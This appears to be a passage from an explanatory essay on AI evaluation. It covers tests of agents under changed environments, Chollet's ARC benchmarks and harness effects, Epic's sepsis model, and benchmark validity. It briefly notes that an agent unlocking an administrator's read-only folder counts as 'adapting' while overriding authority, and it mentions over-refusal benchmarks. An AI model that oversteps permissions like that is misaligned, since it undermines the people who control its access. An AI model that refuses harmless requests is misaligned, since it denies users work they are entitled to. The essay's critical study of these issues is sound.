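| Model | Endless Terminals, ordinary | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, ordinary | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
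| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Across the whole range of models, the ordinary score predicts the score after the change fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.92 on Endless Terminals. It is much less useful for choosing among the best four. GPT-5.4-mini ranks second on both sets of ordinary tasks but fourth on both sets of changed ones. On Endless Terminals it falls 12 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about twice the standard error expected from single attempts at 140 independent tasks.

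To find out why agents fail, Singh and colleagues also told them in the instructions what had changed, but not what to do about it. They report how much of the loss this recovers:

Recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (ordinary success − success when not told)

If an agent succeeds on 80% of ordinary tasks, 50% of changed tasks, and 70% of changed tasks when told about the change, then telling it recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points it lost, a recovery of two-thirds. The real agents also recovered a substantial part of their losses when told. Without being told, they had often encountered evidence of the change but had not worked out the cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat the approach that had failed and then give up.

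The procedure picks changes that break a working solution, so the average loss of 31 points on Endless Terminals doesn't show how much an ordinary software update would lower the score. The procedure also uses GPT-5.5 to design the changes and discards tasks that GPT-5.5 cannot solve, which probably helps GPT-5.5 in the comparison.

In these tests the change is there from the start, so an agent never has to abandon a method that worked earlier. Other tests make the change midway. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), an agent first explores a small world, then one of the rules changes at some point during play. The agent has to report the change as soon as it notices it, and is penalised for reporting too early. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) uses hidden rules that drift over time, so an agent has to decide when to explore again and when to trust what it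 has learned. Current language-model agents struggled to do either, even though the worlds are much simpler than real ones.

A simpler kind of change affects the tools agents use. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests what happens when developers rename a tool's inputs, leave outdated examples in its description or add irrelevant tools. These are anticipated variations. In the main model's final runs, an automatic check could detect 20 of 22 failures on one set of tasks and all 45 on another. Such a check would reject a booking with an unknown field name, but it would accept a mistaken two-minute booking because 2 is a valid number.

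An agent that remembers earlier work may also have outdated memories of a tool that has changed. The hospital's agent would have this problem if it had saved a note that half an hour is a 2. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points out that researchers have not tested how agents adapt in this situation.

### How far designed changes resemble real ones

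Every adaptation score depends on which changes the testers or their software produce. The Monopoly agent, for example, would score very well if most of the changes were to rents, and poorly if most of them introduced new kinds of property. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) estimates how hard a change is from how much it alters the possible solutions, and finds that agents' average pass rates fall as this estimate rises. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) makes a similar case for detecting changes. Evaluators can use such estimates to avoid crediting an agent for a high score that came from easy changes. But they still don't know how often each kind of change occurs in real use, so they can't weight the results to predict how well an agent will perform in real use.

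Developers also prepare an agent differently when they know a change is coming. SAIL-ON's teams helped maintain the list of eight levels, so they knew which broad kinds of change to expect. An objection to all such tests is that any kind of surprise becomes a familiar task once developers know about it.

Simple worlds also make changes easier to notice. Doctor and colleagues describe a planning system for an underwater vehicle whose simulator treated every difference in sensor readings as a real difference in the vehicle's situation. The sea is noisy, so the same situation can produce many different readings. A system built on that assumption will have a very high rate of false alarms, in SAIL-ON's terms. It will keep reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the vehicle may freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users. The engineers had to simplify the sensor readings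 before the vehicle could work in open water. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem with an environment that combines noisy readings, hidden information and changing rules, and lets testers vary them separately.

Most of these tests also count only a completed task as success. That is reasonable in a game, but in a hospital the best response to an unexplained change may be to stop and call somebody. Chadwick and colleagues give partial credit for stopping in a simulated air attack where the range of the enemy's missiles suddenly increases. An agent scores 1 if it destroys the target without losses, 0.5 if it breaks off the mission and 0 if it fails.

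Singh and colleagues define adaptation as completing the original task, and one of their examples of a good response to a read-only folder is to restore write permission. On a real computer, an administrator may have locked the folder for a good reason. An agent that unlocks it has adapted by their measure, but it may also have overridden the administrator's decision without authority.

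## Can a test of the unforeseen avoid becoming one more task to prepare for?

The objection that SAIL-ON's teams knew what kinds of change to expect applies to every test of the unforeseen, because any test is a specified task. Once its makers publish it, developers can train a system for it, and a high score may show only that they prepared well.

Psychologists test people with geometric analogies, in which one shape is to a second as a third is to a shape the person has to choose. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that could solve such problems. Chollet argues that in cases like this it is the developers who solve the test, because they work out the abstract form of the problems and write the solution as code. Psychologists who give people intelligence tests assume that nobody has practised for them, and testers can't easily enforce that with machines.

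His answer is that testers have to take account of what the developers know, as well as what the system has seen.

### Counting the developer as part of the system

Suppose an engineer reads 1,000 of the hospital's letters and then writes routing rules by hand. The program has had no training, so every letter is new to it, including those 1,000. Under the usual definition, which Chollet calls system-centric generalization, routing any letter correctly would count as generalization. Developer-aware generalization treats the engineer and the program as one system, so only letters new to both count.

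Researchers have tried to test broader abilities by putting more tasks into a benchmark, as in the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. But the developers know all the tasks in advance and can practise for each one, so a benchmark of 50 known tasks measures 50 skills. New levels of a familiar video game don't solve the problem either, because in some benchmarks the developers can use the level generator to make as many practice levels as they want.

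To show how far practice alone can go, Chollet imagines a program with a table of millions of game situations and a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and plays its move. With enough entries, it would master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better at a different game than it was at the start. He considers OpenAI Five, a program for the strategy game Dota 2, conceptually similar. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably.

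### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or by giving it more practice, so Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently the system turns knowledge and practice into new skill. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system knows at the start), experience and generalization difficulty.

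Generalization difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can use y. Let Sol be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and TrainSol the shortest one that handles the training cases perfectly. Then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

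This is the share of the solution that somebody still has to add after finding the simplest rule that fits the training cases.

Suppose a booking agent trains only on ordinary weekdays, where the simplest rule that fits is to offer the next free slot. The test also includes public holidays, when most clinics are closed. Suppose the full solution takes 200 bits to write, and turning the weekday rule into that solution takes 50. The generalization difficulty is then 50/200 = 0.25. If the test contained only ordinary weekdays, the weekday rule would already solve it and the difficulty would be zero, so even a perfect score would not show any generalization.

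The developer-aware version also takes into account IS₀, the system as it was before training:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If the developers had built in a holiday calendar and a rule for closed clinics, the agent might need only 4 more bits to use them. The difficulty would fall to 4/200 = 0.02, and the agent would get much less credit for the same correct bookings.

The full measure averages over many tasks and ways of training. For a single task it is roughly

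skill × GD / (P + E)

where P is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start and E is the amount of relevant information it received while learning. Of two systems that reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, the one that needed less knowledge and practice gets the higher value.

Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given task. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. The formula is still useful as a list of what a tester has to control, and Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to control these things in practice.

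### Three versions of ARC

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the version Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one doesn't reveal the rule for the next. To keep prior knowledge equal across solvers, the puzzles require only what developmental psychologists believe people know from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and simple geometry. They use no language or learned symbols such as arrows.

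ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge of the 135 games solved all of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes some of its puzzles and games for practice and keeps the rest hidden. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send the hidden games to those companies, and the games' secrecy depends on the companies not keeping them. The foundation uses a fully private set for contests in which it runs the entries itself. Public and hidden games from the same series still differ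 enough that one contestant, ARC Prize reports, found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level,

level score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. A total of 62.7% can therefore mean different things. A model could match people on levels that carry 62.7% of the weight and fail the others, or it could complete every level with about 26% more actions than a person (1/1.26² ≈ 0.63).

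On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster.

| Model | Tested | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize first reported a best score of 0.37% at the release, then revised its figures. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models, so the newest models did not improve for a while.

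### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games. The difference comes from the harness, ARC Prize's word for the scaffold that connects a model to a game.

A language model can use information from earlier requests only if the harness sends it back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's reasoning stays available, and when the record grows too long, the model works from a summary of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results and cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort.

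| Reasoning | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

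With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra does better with the adapter and its reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The bottom row should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably comes from a fuller record of earlier moves.

OpenAI had made the case for such settings two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper reports that under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every step, and lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI concludes that a benchmark rarely measures a model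 alone, and recommends testing with the settings that its products use. When it launched Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model had reached the top of the benchmark, with a score of 99.9%.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with tools its provider designed for it. The foundation now publishes both results. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

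Others were more critical of how people used the figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The Standard harness may also not treat all companies alike. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

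What matters most for preparation is whether a harness contains knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University and ARC Prize tested a harness built by hand for one known game. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Developer-aware generalization is meant to expose this failure, since the knowledge came from the people who built the harness. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, apply to any long task and contain no hints about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet also distinguishes general settings from harnesses made for the benchmark. So the 99.9% is a fair result for Astra with a working memory, but it can't be fairly compared with the scores of models that didn't have one.

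A score on the public games is much weaker evidence, because anyone can study those levels beforehand. The software company Agno lists two runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%.

### Better at adapting, or better prepared?

Astra played the hidden games well without having seen them before. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This comparison used the adapter, and the median is an easier standard than the benchmark's original baseline, the second-best of ten players. It is still good evidence that Astra learned the games quickly. Astra described each game in a shorthand it invented, with rules for how objects moved and lists of planned steps. When the testers let it write code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding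 paths and later added others for fighting and for predicting patrols.

When the benchmark came out, Chollet also said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. Dismissing the improvement now only because it came so soon would be inconsistent with that statement.

However, the format is public even if the test games are hidden. Anyone can play the 25 public games and learn that levels get harder, that objects follow fixed rules and that a player should begin by trying things out. A company could write thousands of similar games and train a model on them without ever seeing a hidden one. Companies also have a reason to try, since four of the leading ones published ARC scores for their models in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The same report describes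 how familiar models had become with the older puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the testers' instructions had not mentioned it.

The best evidence that a model was prepared for a test comes from another test that companies could not study. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited its lead to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and tied with two other models that it had clearly beaten or might have been expected to beat. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common elements before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a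 game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Witness is one person's benchmark, and there is no equivalent result for Astra.

The action counts measure how much experience a model needs inside a game, which is part of E in Chollet's formula. They leave out what it learned from similar games during training, which belongs in P, and only the company knows how much that was. People also bring years of experience with games and screens, but nobody has trained them on thousands of tasks closely resembling ARC's. By the same reasoning, a low score can be more impressive than it looks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes networks with only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that performed competitively on the puzzles without any pretraining. The best entry in that year's contest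 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. If intelligence means efficiency in learning, a small network without pretraining could rank above a large model with a much higher score.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Training on many varied games can teach a model to explore and test its guesses, and those habits are useful elsewhere. The source of the ability doesn't matter to someone who needs an agent for new puzzle games, but it matters a lot for predicting how the agent will cope with a situation nobody prepared it for. The score doesn't show where the ability came from.

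What a score measures therefore depends on when the test was taken. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the models already available had been built with little or no knowledge of it, although an early version had been public since the summer of 2025. Their scores below 1% came closest to measuring developer-aware generalization, though a harness that discarded their reasoning may have lowered some of them. By September, scores on the same games were a less pure measure of it. Testers who want another such measurement need a new format, and they need one more often than before. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took 14 months to rise from 3.0% to 92.5%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a per cent to 62.7% in less than six. ARC Prize is already working on the next generation and is considering tests of open-ended innovation.

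The hospital manager can apply the same idea on a small scale. Before buying a booking agent, she can ask two experienced clerks to write down a dozen strange cases from past years, then try them on each agent without telling any supplier what they were. Twelve cases are too few for a precise success rate, but they are new to the developers. If she reuses them next year, she should assume that the developers already know them.

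### No system is good at everything

A deeper objection is that nothing could pass a test of the wholly unforeseen. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for optimization, which states that all methods do only as well as random guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

In a simple prediction task, the predictor sees two binary digits and has to name the third. Of the eight possible sequences, a rule that repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and a rule that always chooses the opposite is right for the other four. Every other rule is also right for exactly four, because each of the four possible beginnings has two continuations and the rule can name only one. If every sequence is equally likely, no rule predicts better than any other.

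Chollet accepts the theorem but denies that it applies to the problems people care about. The theorem gives every conceivable problem the same weight, while the real world has regularities. If the digits stand for rainy and dry days, predicting that the next digit will match the last is a good rule, because the weather tends to persist. A learner succeeds by making assumptions that fit its surroundings, and people are born with some assumptions that fit the world they live in.

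Those assumptions also have limits. People come close to the best possible answer when they look for a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow when they look for the longest route. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they are useless on the surface of Venus.

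He concludes that testers always have to say which range of tasks they mean, and he chooses the tasks that people deal with. This makes it possible to test for the unforeseen, but only for the kinds of surprise that the chosen range allows. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world, which is one reason it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Success in a puzzle game is weak evidence that a robot taxi can deal with a police officer who waves it through a red light.

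### Should AI specialize instead?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make the more radical argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people aren't general at all and that AI researchers shouldn't aim for generality. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They also argue that a system that spreads limited resources over everything will lose to one that concentrates on a few tasks. They propose judging AI by how fast it can learn new tasks that matter, including ones people can't do.

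Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. They add that people feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

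That reply works against a claim about unlimited resources, but it does little to weaken Chollet's position. He also says that people are specialized and that what counts is learning new skills efficiently. The paper rejects his definition because he describes human intelligence as general "in a limited sense", which it calls a contradiction in terms. This disagreement is mostly about the word "general", since a tester who follows either view would give a system tasks it hasn't met and measure how quickly it masters them.

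The no-free-lunch theorem also makes the case for specialized systems look stronger than it is. The theorem rules out a system that does well on every conceivable problem, but real tasks share a lot, so learning one can help with another. General-purpose models reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best system built for the 2025 contest reached 24%. The comparison isn't fair, because the contest was months earlier and strictly limited computing power, but there is no sign in these scores that the specialists had an advantage.

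Testers can measure speed of adaptation, which is a great advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that judging AI by what it can already do means adding benchmarks forever. But developers can prepare for a speed test as easily as for any other. Suppose one booking agent has trained on the records of 300 hospitals and learns the routines of a new one in a day, while another has never seen a hospital and needs three days. The manager should buy the first. But she can't tell from these figures which agent would learn faster in a line of work that neither developer had thought of, and it may well be the slower one.

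## What does a score tell us when a system is put to a new use?

Buyers rarely use a system exactly where and how its makers tested it. A hospital may buy a model trained on data from other hospitals' patients, use its letter-routing model for a second task, or pay for a general-purpose language model that has no fixed task. In each case, the buyer has a score measured under other conditions and must decide how far it still applies.

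### The same task in another hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, which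 was within the range Epic suggested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and cared about when sepsis began. Epic's score therefore measured something slightly different from what doctors wanted to know.

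The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. This is a shortcut like those in the chest X-ray models, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so at worst the model did no better than guessing.

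Epic released a second version in 2022. It adjusts to each hospital's past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

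| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. But a hospital can't just copy another's threshold, since the one that catches 60% of cases is 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

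Nor does the best AUC bring the most trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer there. If s is the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, f the share of other visits that it correctly leaves alone, and p the share of visits with sepsis, then

share of alerts that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

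At MetroHealth, s is 0.60, f is 0.96 and p is 0.018, so about 22% of alerts are right (the published 20% comes from unrounded figures). If s and f stayed the same but 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, about half of the alerts would be right, even though the model would be no better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

The last row of the table shows patients whom the score leaves out. The model can't give a reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. If these patients count as missed, the share of cases caught in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699). Counting them all as missed may be too harsh, because some were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

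All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without that step. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

Before relying on such a model, a hospital can settle much of this by running it for a few months without showing staff its warnings, comparing those warnings with what happened to the patients, and choosing its own threshold.

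### What changes when the task changes

The sepsis model was at least supposed to do the same job everywhere. Suppose instead that the hospital manager wants her letter-routing model to sort patients' emails by urgency. Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, offer a formal way to work out what this involves. They describe a task as

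T = (E, F, t, P)

where E is the set of states the environment can be in, F the states that extra requirements allow, t the goal, expressed as a rule for which result should follow from which starting point, and P the measure of performance.

All four change when the model handles emails instead of letters. The environment now contains misspelt messages from worried people instead of letters from clinics. An extra requirement might be that no urgent email waits overnight. The goal is to assign a level of urgency instead of a department, and the right measure of performance is probably the number of urgent messages missed. The model's score of 98.9% was measured on letters, with the old P, t and E.

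By this definition, even using the sepsis model in Michigan was a new task, because the patients and what counted as a correct warning had both changed. Calling it "the same task" made the old score seem more relevant than it was.

Mayer and colleagues also describe what has to change inside the system. Each system has a configuration, such as the numbers in a neural network or the tools on a machine. If somebody already knows a suitable configuration for the new task, the only expense is switching to it, which they call the reconfiguration cost. If nobody knows one, the system also has to search or learn, and the total is the adaption cost. It is infinite if the system can't find any configuration that works. A system's adaptability is then

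α = −E[c(S, Hₙ, T)]

where c is the adaption cost for system S on a new task T after a history Hₙ of n earlier tasks. E here means the average over the tasks the system is likely to meet. Cheaper adaptation gives a higher value.

An invented example shows why a score on the first task can't substitute for this. Two systems do every task equally well once they have adapted, and both then need five hours of staff time to run each task. System A needs 20 hours of staff time to adapt to each task. System B needs 40 hours to adapt to its first task, 15 for its second and five for each later one, because it reuses what it has learned.

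| Total hours after | 1 task | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| System B | 45 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |

A manager who has one task should buy A. If she expects five tasks and has less than 100 hours, she needs B. Manufacturers face the same choice. An assembly line makes one product efficiently, while a workshop with general-purpose machines can make many products, but each costs more to make.

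Unforeseen uses remain difficult under the formalism, because to calculate adaptability the manager needs a list of the tasks she might want and how likely each one is. Mayer and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can rigorously measure beforehand how closely two tasks are related. If the new task has nothing in common with the old ones, experience can make the search for a configuration slower than starting at random. The manager can still try the system on two or three different jobs and record the hours each one takes.

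### A medical adviser that works well alone

People can give a general-purpose language model a new task by typing a different request, with little or no reconfiguration. Many ask about their health. These models do well in medical examinations, so one might expect them to give good health advice.

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

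| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had most of the knowledge that the participants needed, but much of it didn't reach their answers. Participants often didn't tell the model important details, and they didn't always include a relevant condition in their answer when the model suggested one.

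Suppose people pass on the essential symptoms in 60% of conversations and recognize the right suggestion 60% of the time when the model gives it (both figures are invented). A model that is right 95% of the time when it has those symptoms would then lead to a correct answer in 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 34% of cases. More medical knowledge could raise only the model's 95% accuracy, by at most five points. Asking better questions could greatly increase how often people pass on the essential symptoms, but an examination with complete case descriptions doesn't test whether a model asks any.

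The trial also found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly conversations with real people would go. The result for simulated patients matters because using them is the obvious cheaper alternative to recruiting 1,298 people.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more carefully than someone who has read about one. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may hold better conversations, but a higher score on a medical exam would be poor evidence of that.

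### How well do benchmarks measure general abilities?

A buyer who can't test every use would like to know the model's general abilities instead. If it reasons well, it should reason well about letters, emails and appointments. But reasoning is a construct, which she can't observe directly, so she has to rely on benchmarks said to measure it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers support such claims. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, all from leading conferences. 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than a tenth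 of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

One of their examples shows how an unsuitable sample can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle awkward numbers, which are hard for language models. The questions are fine for their original purpose of testing teenagers, but anyone who reuses them also inherits a choice of numbers that made sense only for that purpose.

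The review leaves out most benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and when two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately. It also shows what the articles contain rather than whether the benchmarks work, so a benchmark with no stated justification may still be a good one.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a benchmark that measures something else.

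The reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks more strongly than the concept it was meant to measure did.

A poor score on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may reflect bad reasoning rather than prejudice. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model could answer "John" for either reason. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other benchmarks of bias. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial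 models.

The method can detect a real difference. A model scores well on refusal benchmarks by turning down harmful requests, but loses points on over-refusal benchmarks if it turns down harmless ones. The two kinds of benchmark rank models in nearly opposite orders, as their makers intended.

The result for knowledge and reasoning needs more caution. The open models in the study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a huge model will beat a tiny one at almost everything. The knowledge and reasoning rankings would therefore agree even if the two abilities were entirely separate, just as adults beat small children at both chess and weightlifting. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect. The agreement still helps a buyer choosing from a wide range of models, because a model that scores well on one benchmark will probably score well on the next.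 It helps her much less in choosing between the two or three best models, and it doesn't show which ability her task needs.

### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to supply that last piece of information in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate the demands of each task and the abilities of each model on the same scales.

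A forerunner of this idea appears in *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022). They studied simulated agents that had to find a reward in an arena. Because an average success rate depends on the mix of trials, they proposed recording the reward's distance and size in each trial, then working out how distant and how small a reward each agent can find.

Zhou and colleagues extend this to language models with 18 scales. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and has a written guide that describes the levels with examples. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

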